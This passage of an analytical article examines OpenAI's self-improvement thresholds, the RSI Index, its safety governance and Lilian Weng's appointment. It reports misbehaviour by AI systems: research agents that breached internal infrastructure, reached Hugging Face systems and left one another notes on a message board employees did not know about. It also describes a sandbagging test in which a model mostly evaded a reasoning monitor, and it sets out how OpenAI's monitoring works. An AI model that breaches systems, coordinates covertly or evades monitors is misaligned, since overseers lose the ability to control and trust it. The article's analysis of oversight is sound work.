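Companies could coordinate a slowdown only if they knew what their rivals were doing. In comments on the September data, OpenAI staff warned that by default only a few laboratories could see RSI happening, and asked other companies to publish similar figures. Companies also need to be open about monitoring. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises. It does not say in the system card what that limit is, and Mowshowitz argues that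 OpenAI needs to name it for other companies to follow its example.

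## What would make OpenAI slow or stop this work?

OpenAI has promised to halt development of any model that can fully automate AI research until it has specified adequate safeguards. It says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was still below the lower of its two self-improvement thresholds. OpenAI did slow part of its research that summer, but its reasons were a security breach and Astra's hacking ability.

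### The High and Critical thresholds

The promise comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force, although OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. It covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader category, "model autonomy", because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict.

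A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet the company's High standard, including strict access limits, isolation between computing jobs, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits.

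If a model reaches the framework's Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard. A model reaches the threshold when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

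The lagging indicator would come very late. If OpenAI waited four months before accepting that the faster pace was sustained, it would have built about four new model generations by then.

The result would also depend on how OpenAI measured a generation, which the framework doesn't specify. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, so by that measure alone the company has been above the fivefold threshold for months. This probably doesn't count as crossing the threshold, because the improvement from o1 to o3 came much more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, and AI may have caused only part of the fall in loss. Another company could still interpret the same framework and data differently.

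Crossing the High threshold for self-improvement would change little in practice. OpenAI's newest models already need High-level security because of their cyber and biological capabilities. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. A High rating in self-improvement doesn't by itself require those safeguards, even though the agents that do OpenAI's research work inside the company. The rating would mainly be a warning to prepare for the Critical threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI will need to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then.

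### Who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on each model the framework covers before deploying it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score isn't decisive by itself. It can recommend safeguards, ask for a deeper investigation or conclude that the model hasn't reached the level in question.

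The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. That person can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and can decide without consulting the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. But the board's safety and security committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The arrangements below that level are less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

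The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. A rule that applied only to products would be of little use against RSI, because a model can help build its successor before any customer has access to it.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. OpenAI gave the same ratings to new versions of Sol and Luna in August. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. It is unclear how OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement, and GPT-6 Astra's rating is not a reliable guide to the newer model's.

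OpenAI based the self-improvement ratings of GPT-5.6 and Astra on five tests. It introduced these tests with GPT-5.6 because models were nearing full marks on one older test, and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

The test closest to daily work at OpenAI uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The test also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41) and Sol scored 68.3% (28 of 41). OpenAI says Astra's score is below its indicative threshold for High, but doesn't state the threshold in its discussion of the result.

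Three of the other tests cover parts of training a model. In KernelGen 1P, an agent writes and speeds up kernels for OpenAI's own hardware; kernels are the small programs that do the calculations on a chip. In NanoGPT, the agent has one graphics processor and must train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. In PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours to improve a model that has only been through pretraining. It chooses the data and the training method, and an AI judge gives it no points if it trains on the test questions. The fifth test, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 machine-learning competition problems.

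These tests show that Astra is better than Sol at several kinds of research engineering, but they don't directly measure whether a model reaches the High threshold. That threshold is defined by how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, and converting a benchmark score into an assistant's worth of work would require further evidence.

Some of that evidence now exists. In OpenAI's November survey, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for the most advanced agents. If every researcher had an assistant as productive as a colleague, a team could do the same work with half its members, so this rough comparison suggests OpenAI was not far below High by the autumn. But respondents may not have been comparing against the framework's 2024 baseline. Agents also completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, and a mid-career engineer who failed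 more than half of such tasks would not be "highly performant".

OpenAI announced its research intern three days after it published Astra's rating. The two are compatible, because an intern who needs direction is worth less than an experienced engineer. However, the size of that gap is a matter of judgement, which OpenAI makes itself.

The tests also work only if the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this result isn't evidence that it held back on the self-improvement tests. But it does make a low score weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold. The framework suggests that if a model may be underperforming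 on purpose, OpenAI should find a way to draw out its real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate.

### What the RSI Index measures

OpenAI combines tests of this kind into a single score called the RSI Index. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, gives Sol 57.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 41.7%. The announcement says that the tests are based on real AI research tasks, including debugging, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. It lists four individual results alongside the index:

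| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

OpenAI must weight some tests more than others, rescale the scores or include further tests to calculate the index, but the announcement doesn't explain which. A simple average of these four results would give Sol about 47%, which is different from its index score. Adding one more test to the average wouldn't explain the index either, because Luna would have to score 105% on that test to reach 41.9%.

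The weights matter because Sol improved much more on some tests than on others. It gained 32 points over GPT-5.5 on kernels but only 7 on NanoGPT. OpenAI reports an overall gain of 16.2 points, but the same four results could produce anything from 7 to 32, depending on the weights.

It would be a mistake to read 57.9% as more than halfway to RSI, because 100% on these tests doesn't represent RSI. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the agent saves:

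score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

A perfect score would mean training a language model in zero time. The best human solution scores 72.38% by training about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline, and Sol scores 9.69% by training about 1.1 times as fast. On PostTrainBench Lite, by contrast, an agent gets full marks for matching an existing finished version of the model. On the debugging test, it gets full marks for fixing bugs that people at OpenAI have already fixed. A model could get full marks on both and still be unable to decide what its successor should be like or how to train it at full scale.

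The index also doesn't test whether improvement compounds, which Srikanth and colleagues tried to test with AIDE². OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 gain is "accelerating internal research across the board", but a set of tests can't establish this claim about its researchers' work.

Still, the index is useful for comparing models run on the same tests. Sol beat GPT-5.5 on all four published tests, so it is very likely a better research engineer. The 1.6-point gap between Sol and the cheaper Terra means less, since Terra did better on two of the four. Outsiders can also consult Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), which is a separate benchmark despite its name. It compares models' research on language models with published, human and frontier-model results.

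### The July incident and the pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure and reached Hugging Face systems. OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down its container service, which gives models isolated environments for running code during training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

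OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some reinforcement learning on Astra-class models continued between 20 July and 6 August, although most of its computing power went to testing the new safety and security measures. Other projects resumed once OpenAI had checked them individually. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

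The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already built a model with Critical cyber capabilities. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the incident didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works". Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, one that gave an attacker deep control of an operating system.

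On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It moved the model's workloads to more secure research environments and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model, and the company released Astra two days later.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement that it might be Critical. The framework allows this, because development has to halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that its safeguards met it. The safeguards included encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, stronger refusals of harmful requests and monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

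A Critical rating in self-improvement could therefore lead to a delay of weeks rather than a long halt. But adequate safeguards would probably be harder to find than for cybersecurity. Many cybersecurity safeguards limit what a model can reach or whom it will help. With self-improvement, the framework's concern is that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people can identify them. Isolating a model doesn't solve that problem if its research results are still used to develop the next one.

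The new safeguards also have a lasting effect on research. Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

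OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. With a fixed number of chips for that work, the overhead would reduce the work done by about 17%, since 1/1.2 is 0.83. The overhead will matter more as agents use a larger share of OpenAI's compute. In the six months before the GPT-5.6 launch, the share of research compute used to run coding agents internally grew 100-fold.

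OpenAI also required new Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then restricted their use for a period. This adds a check to the self-improvement loop, because a model that fails can't help develop its successor. The check's value depends on whether the tests can distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

### Where Astra's computing power went

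The restrictions of 7 August were a small natural experiment in slowing down one model. Over the following week, computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that this increase offset about 85% of the decline.

From these percentages one can work out the relative sizes of the two allocations. If Astra's allocation beforehand was *A* and the other models' was *B*, then

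0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Setting Astra's earlier allocation at 100 units gives:

| | Before the restrictions | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Astra lost more than half of its computing power, but total computing power fell by only about 2%. Colleagues of the people who compiled the figures said they had found other uses for Astra's chips. The July shutdown had a much broader effect because models of every kind needed the container service.

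OpenAI's August restrictions were meant to keep Astra, a model with dangerous hacking skills, out of environments that might not contain it, and running fewer Astra workloads served that purpose. The restrictions would have done much less to give alignment research time to catch up, because OpenAI moved the chips to other models. If researchers discover a better training method on an older model, they can use it to train Astra's successor.

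OpenAI could also restrict Astra without leaving expensive chips idle, so it had less reason to put off the decision. Pausing all research would be a greater sacrifice, and a company under pressure from competitors would probably be slower to do it.

The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed over one week. Some of the increase for other models may have been a recovery from the July shutdown that would have happened anyway. Computing power is also a poor measure of the research's value. An experiment on an older model may teach researchers less than the same experiment on Astra, so progress could have slowed by more than 2%.

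Even so, a rule that pauses only the most capable model is unlikely to slow a laboratory's research by much. For a general slowdown, a regulator would have to limit the total computing power used for capability research, or require companies to use the chips freed by the pause for something else, such as alignment research. OpenAI similarly says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use computing power that comes under new controls.

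### Tracking progress across the industry

OpenAI wants governments to require companies to report on their progress toward RSI. It proposed this in its June policy blueprint and again in September, when it said the requirement should apply to OpenAI too. Until such a requirement exists, it plans to keep publishing its own figures while protecting security and proprietary information.

Mandatory reports would make a coordinated slowdown easier, and they would also help outsiders judge whether a company had crossed its own thresholds. But the reports would need common definitions. OpenAI's RSI Index would be little use for comparing companies while the index's weighting remains unexplained, and a report on one model's computing power would have missed most of what happened in August.

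Reporting doesn't oblige anyone to stop, and OpenAI looks to international standards for that. In its September policy essay, it promised to advocate compatible approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", even if that means slower progress in capabilities. It also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. These promises are weaker than a pledge to stop at a particular point, but they address the problem that no company wants to stop alone.

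Some legal requirements already exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it covers loss of control as a risk category. But when OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so the thresholds for self-improvement are still mostly OpenAI's own.

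### Rules that OpenAI can change

Critics object that OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has passed them. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that GPT-5.5's system card named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The self-improvement section of Astra's system card doesn't report any outside tests either. The framework provides for independent evaluation, but only if OpenAI decides a model needs it and a suitable evaluator is available.

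According to the same critique, independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing. This seems feasible for the engineering tests, which an outside organisation could run under confidentiality, much as METR examined internal data at Anthropic. The High threshold itself would be harder to assess, because an evaluator would need access to OpenAI's daily work to observe how much its researchers gain from their agents.

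Another objection is that the framework leaves its most important requirement undefined. OpenAI promises to halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards, but the framework sets no standard for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comment on version 2, makes a related argument about safeguards generally: because the framework doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, it "isn't much of a commitment". The comment credits version 2 with taking misalignment during internal use more seriously than the previous version did.

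OpenAI can also amend the framework by the same process it uses for other decisions. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. There is good reason to allow changes, because a fixed rule could prove too weak as easily as too strict. OpenAI wrote the current thresholds when o3 was its newest example of a generational improvement, and nobody then knew how research agents would develop.

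The timing of the latest revision is less reassuring. Version 2 said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra might be at that level by the time *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the rewrite. If the same happens with self-improvement, OpenAI could be writing its Critical safeguards while a model that needs them is already speeding up the research.

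In July, OpenAI showed that it was willing to act before a threshold required it to. It shut down a service that its research depended on and paused important training more than two weeks before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. But the agents had attacked another company before it acted, which made the danger hard to dispute. Research that gradually becomes too fast to oversee may never produce such a clear signal.

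Competition could weaken the rules further. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI relax its own. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Its standards could still fall as its rivals' do, and OpenAI would decide how far.

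## What does it mean to give this work to a former head of safety?

OpenAI has confirmed that Weng leads a team that speeds up its research, including its work on RSI. It has not said that she is in charge of RSI across the company. A blog post, 0dev's *Lilian Weng Rejoins OpenAI to Lead Recursive Self-Improvement AI Team*, says she leads a new team for self-improving models, but it cites no source.

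Weng's safety background could matter a great deal or hardly at all. OpenAI may have put someone who understands safeguards in the part of the company that gives research agents their tools and permissions, or it may have hired a strong research leader whose old job has little to do with what she now has to deliver.

### Who is responsible for safety now

When Weng returned, OpenAI was looking for someone to do her old job. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded her as head of Safety Systems in 2024, left at the end of July 2026. WIRED reported that chief research officer Chen had just put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems and reports to Glaese. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen. By mid-August OpenAI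 was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the "interim".

Chen told staff in a memo that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Weng's job is to speed up the research further. If she succeeds, Jain's teams will have more models to test and less time for each.

The Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities and plans safeguards against them, is part of Safety Systems. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI denied this to Engadget, which corrected its article and renamed it *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). According to OpenAI, Preparedness has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The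 Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says that he now works on the implications of self-improving AI. The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, since in both, different people handle different risks.

Security has a separate chain of command. It moved under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in spring 2026, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an Intelligibberish blog post that cites The Information.

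The board's safety and security committee sits above all of these teams. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, and its first members included Altman, Pachocki, Schulman, Mądry and Weng, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, so executives were helping to oversee their own work. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent of management, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and could delay a launch. Weng therefore once had a formal voice in the company's safety decisions, but OpenAI has not announced a similar role for her since she came back.

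### The people OpenAI hires to make RSI safe

OpenAI has separate posts for the safety side of self-improvement, and they are in Preparedness. Business Insider first reported an advertisement for one in May 2026. The salary was then $295,000 to $445,000, and the duties included protecting models from data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. By October the range had risen to between $380,000 and $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, the October version, describes the job as preparing for accelerated AI development that "may culminate in recursive self-improvement". It lists seven areas of work:

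| Area | What the work involves |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Finding ways to monitor models that still work when the models surpass people |
| Automated auditing | Searching records of real use for the worst misbehaviour, and provoking rare failures before release |
| Rigorous monitorability | Attacking OpenAI's own measures of reward hacking, sandbagging and scheming, and preparing for a time when nobody can rely on a model's written reasoning |
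| Model behaviour science | Running experiments on how misaligned models are, which may include training some to misbehave |
| Coordination and verification | Building prototypes of ways to check that developers comply with future safety agreements |
| AI R&D risk measurement | Tracking how close AI is to automating OpenAI's technical staff |
| RSI safety cases | Maintaining the arguments that the work is safe enough, and looking for what they miss |

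These duties hardly overlap with Weng's confirmed job. In the sixth area, Preparedness would measure how well her team had succeeded. This division of labour is sensible because a team that speeds up research shouldn't be the only judge of how dangerous the faster research has become.

The advertisement also shows how little authority the posts carry, since a successful applicant has to "secure buy-in from other staff" when necessary. These researchers would benefit from having someone in Weng's position who already understood what they were asking for. OpenAI was still recruiting for Preparedness in October, which fits its denial that it had closed the team, but the company does not say how many people do this work.

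### Why the appointment could help

The best argument for the appointment is inferred from Weng's career, since OpenAI has not made it publicly. After years of building and testing safeguards at OpenAI, she has probably seen many of them fail. Anyone who builds a harness for research agents decides what the agents can read, change and contact. These are safety decisions even if the harness is only meant to save researchers time.

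The Hugging Face incident shows how much can depend on such a decision. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that for months before the attack, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The shared files that Weng recommends for agents' work could also serve as a message board. A designer who has worked in safety might have a monitor read everything the agents leave for one another from the start.

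Such controls are also much cheaper to build in at the beginning. After the incident, OpenAI had to add stronger isolation to research systems that were already running. OpenAI says this "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and by mid-August it still had not moved many Astra workloads to the new environments.

Chen and Brockman argue more generally for integration. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Chen wants safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches, and that Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW adds that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, because the people writing the assessments aren't closest to the models. None of them was talking about Weng, but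 if safety works better close to the engineering, giving a research team an experienced safety leader is one way to integrate the two.

OpenAI's stated goals also combine the two kinds of work. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. Fortune notes that some people expect RSI to produce a breakthrough in AI safety. Someone has to give the automated researchers alignment problems to work on, and a former head of safety seems more likely to do that than most research managers. This is again an inference, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what her team's agents work on.

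How relevant her experience is depends on the kind of safety she worked on. When OpenAI reorganised its safety work in 2023, it made Safety Systems responsible for deploying models safely and a separate team, Superalignment, responsible for the problem of AI that surpasses people, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Weng ran Safety Systems. She also briefly ran Preparedness, but most of her work concerned harmful answers and misuse of the product. An agent that quietly sabotages alignment research is a different problem, and hardly anyone had practical experience with it in 2024.

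### Why it might change little

A research team is judged on its progress, and safeguards can make progress look slower. This objection, too, is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the goals it set for Weng. But its main success rate for October counts only the tasks that agents finish unaided. Suppose agents finish 46 of every 100 tasks unaided, and Weng's team then requires them to ask a person before changing any shared code. If ten of those 46 tasks involve such a change, the success rate drops to 36%, even if all ten still get done.

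OpenAI's first goal has a similar imbalance. OpenAI has set a deadline of March 2028 for the automated researcher, but no date for solving alignment and no measure of whether people are still part of the loop. A team that falls behind will usually protect the work that has a deadline.

Weng's past experience also gives her no power to stop a training run. Under the Preparedness Framework, that decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates. OpenAI does expect research teams to help pause a run after a serious alert, so Weng could perhaps halt one of her own team's runs. Nothing public suggests that she could halt anyone else's. In November the company introduced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as a way to "track and stop AI workloads", but how much the tool matters depends on the authority of the people allowed to use it.

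Several critics have made the point about authority, although they were writing about OpenAI's organisation, not Weng. Critics cited in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that safety staff who answer to research managers are less independent and find it harder to delay a launch. Intelligibberish objects that safety now sits below research when it should oversee it, and aidatumpoint argues that this structure matters more than how many safety leaders have left. Their objection applies more strongly to someone who works in research and has no announced safety duties.

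OpenAI's safety staff had already lost Weng in 2024, so her new appointment did not take a senior colleague away from them. But they did miss the chance to get her back while her old job was open. Neither side has said whether OpenAI offered her that job. She may well not have wanted it, since she had asked for a limited job and this one meant running a large department through a reorganisation. Scandinaro's move out of the top job at Preparedness is a clearer loss for that team, though his new work may turn out to be mostly about safety.

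The appointment could also reassure people without changing anything. The Chinese site CFi.CN called Weng an AI safety expert in its headline, and a reader might conclude that the work would be done carefully. IBTimes UK wrote about the job advertisement in May that a credible safety operation could help OpenAI with investors when it goes public. But it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of using Weng in this way, because it told reporters that she would accelerate research, and most of the emphasis on her safety background came from the press.

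### What the record suggests

OpenAI has made larger safety commitments than this one and dropped them. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, but people familiar with the team later said it never got that much. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered his resignation.

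Other researchers followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people, and that about 16 remained by August. Weng's department grew to more than 80 people, according to AINews. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because her department included policy experts and did much of the everyday work of keeping ChatGPT safe. Still, they suggest that OpenAI found it easier to keep investing in safety work that its products needed than in AGI safety.

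Teams also tended to end when their leaders left. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned. It disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left the company. Gizmodo has joked about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders.

Preparedness has lasted longer, but it has had at least four leaders in under three years. Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research job the next summer (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). A former senior employee said that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Weng took over the team from him and left four months later. Another leader stepped down in 2025, and Scandinaro led it for about five months in 2026.

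This history counts against the idea that one good appointment can make RSI safe. Weng might leave again, or OpenAI might reorganise her team, but the code they write may outlast those changes. If her team makes monitoring a fixed part of the harness, every researcher who uses the harness will be monitored by default until someone deliberately removes the feature. So the appointment is most likely to help through the tools she leaves behind.

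The pause of summer 2026 is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, because it suggests that people responsible for research progress can accept a significant delay. Forlini describes it as the first time the company paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and it came just after safety moved under research. Research leaders defended the pause publicly. Pachocki told reporters that the industry needed tools to coordinate this sort of pacing between laboratories and countries, and Forkast quotes Glaese as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

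However, TNW points out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision in August. The pause also followed an attack on another company, so it is weaker evidence of how research leaders would respond to a danger that only their own safety staff could see.

David Robinson doubts that OpenAI's habits have changed enough. He spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned this autumn. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that failures do more damage as the technology becomes more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He blames the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security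 practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If Robinson is right, Weng's influence on researchers' daily work could matter more than her title, but she would be one person working against the whole company's habits.

### How NASA separated safety from the schedule

Robinson wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. NASA is a closer parallel on the question of who should have authority, because it had to decide whether the people running a project should also judge its risks.

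The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 and its seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers never obtained them. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the managers had grown to see it as a repair problem. They were also under pressure to meet a tight schedule.

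The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for deciding every request for an exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA later gave its engineering, safety and medical officers their own lines of authority, so that someone who disagrees with a project manager can appeal to someone above the manager.

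It's hard to tell how much this helped. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing another crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

At OpenAI, a similar authority would set the rules about what research agents may read, change and run. If Weng's team wanted agents to edit shared training code without review, it would have to ask someone outside the research organisation for an exception. The safety teams currently answer to Chen through Glaese, and Weng's team probably answers to him too, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, Chen would have to settle any dispute between them while also being responsible for the pace of research.

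The comparison has limits because a harness may change several times a day, while a shuttle changed slowly enough for an engineer to spend weeks on one exception. An independent authority at OpenAI would therefore have to approve whole classes of change in advance. It would also need people who understood the newest agents, most of whom work in research. The Columbia board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and Robinson takes a similar view of OpenAI.

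In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover how to resolve disputes and when the assessors can publish. This makes it harder for the company to be the only judge of its own work, but an assessor who finds a problem is still in a weaker position than an engineer whose approval NASA needs before a flight.

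### Signs to look for

The simplest evidence would be a published mandate for Weng's team that includes safety targets the team could miss, such as targets for the share of agent sessions that a monitor reads or for how often agents exceed their permissions. A general promise to accelerate research responsibly would show very little.

It would also help to know who can block what. A veto over unsafe tools would let Weng act on her safety experience, but she would still be judging her own team's work. It would be a stronger check if the self-improvement lead in Preparedness could block changes to the harness, and if OpenAI named that person. A right of appeal to the board's safety committee would strengthen the veto further, because Chen and Altman could not simply overrule it.

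Safety results from Weng's team would count in favour of the appointment, especially if they reported a loss of performance. For instance, the team might publish a harness that halved reward hacking but made agents 10% slower. If OpenAI then adopted it for its own researchers, that would be good evidence that safety was affecting how the company does research. A year of publications only about speed would suggest the opposite, as would a steady movement of staff from Safety Systems into her team.

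TNW proposes judging OpenAI by whether it announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the problem first. The equivalent test for Weng would be whether she holds back a tool that her team has finished and researchers want because its safeguards aren't ready. Outsiders would learn of such a decision only if OpenAI disclosed it.
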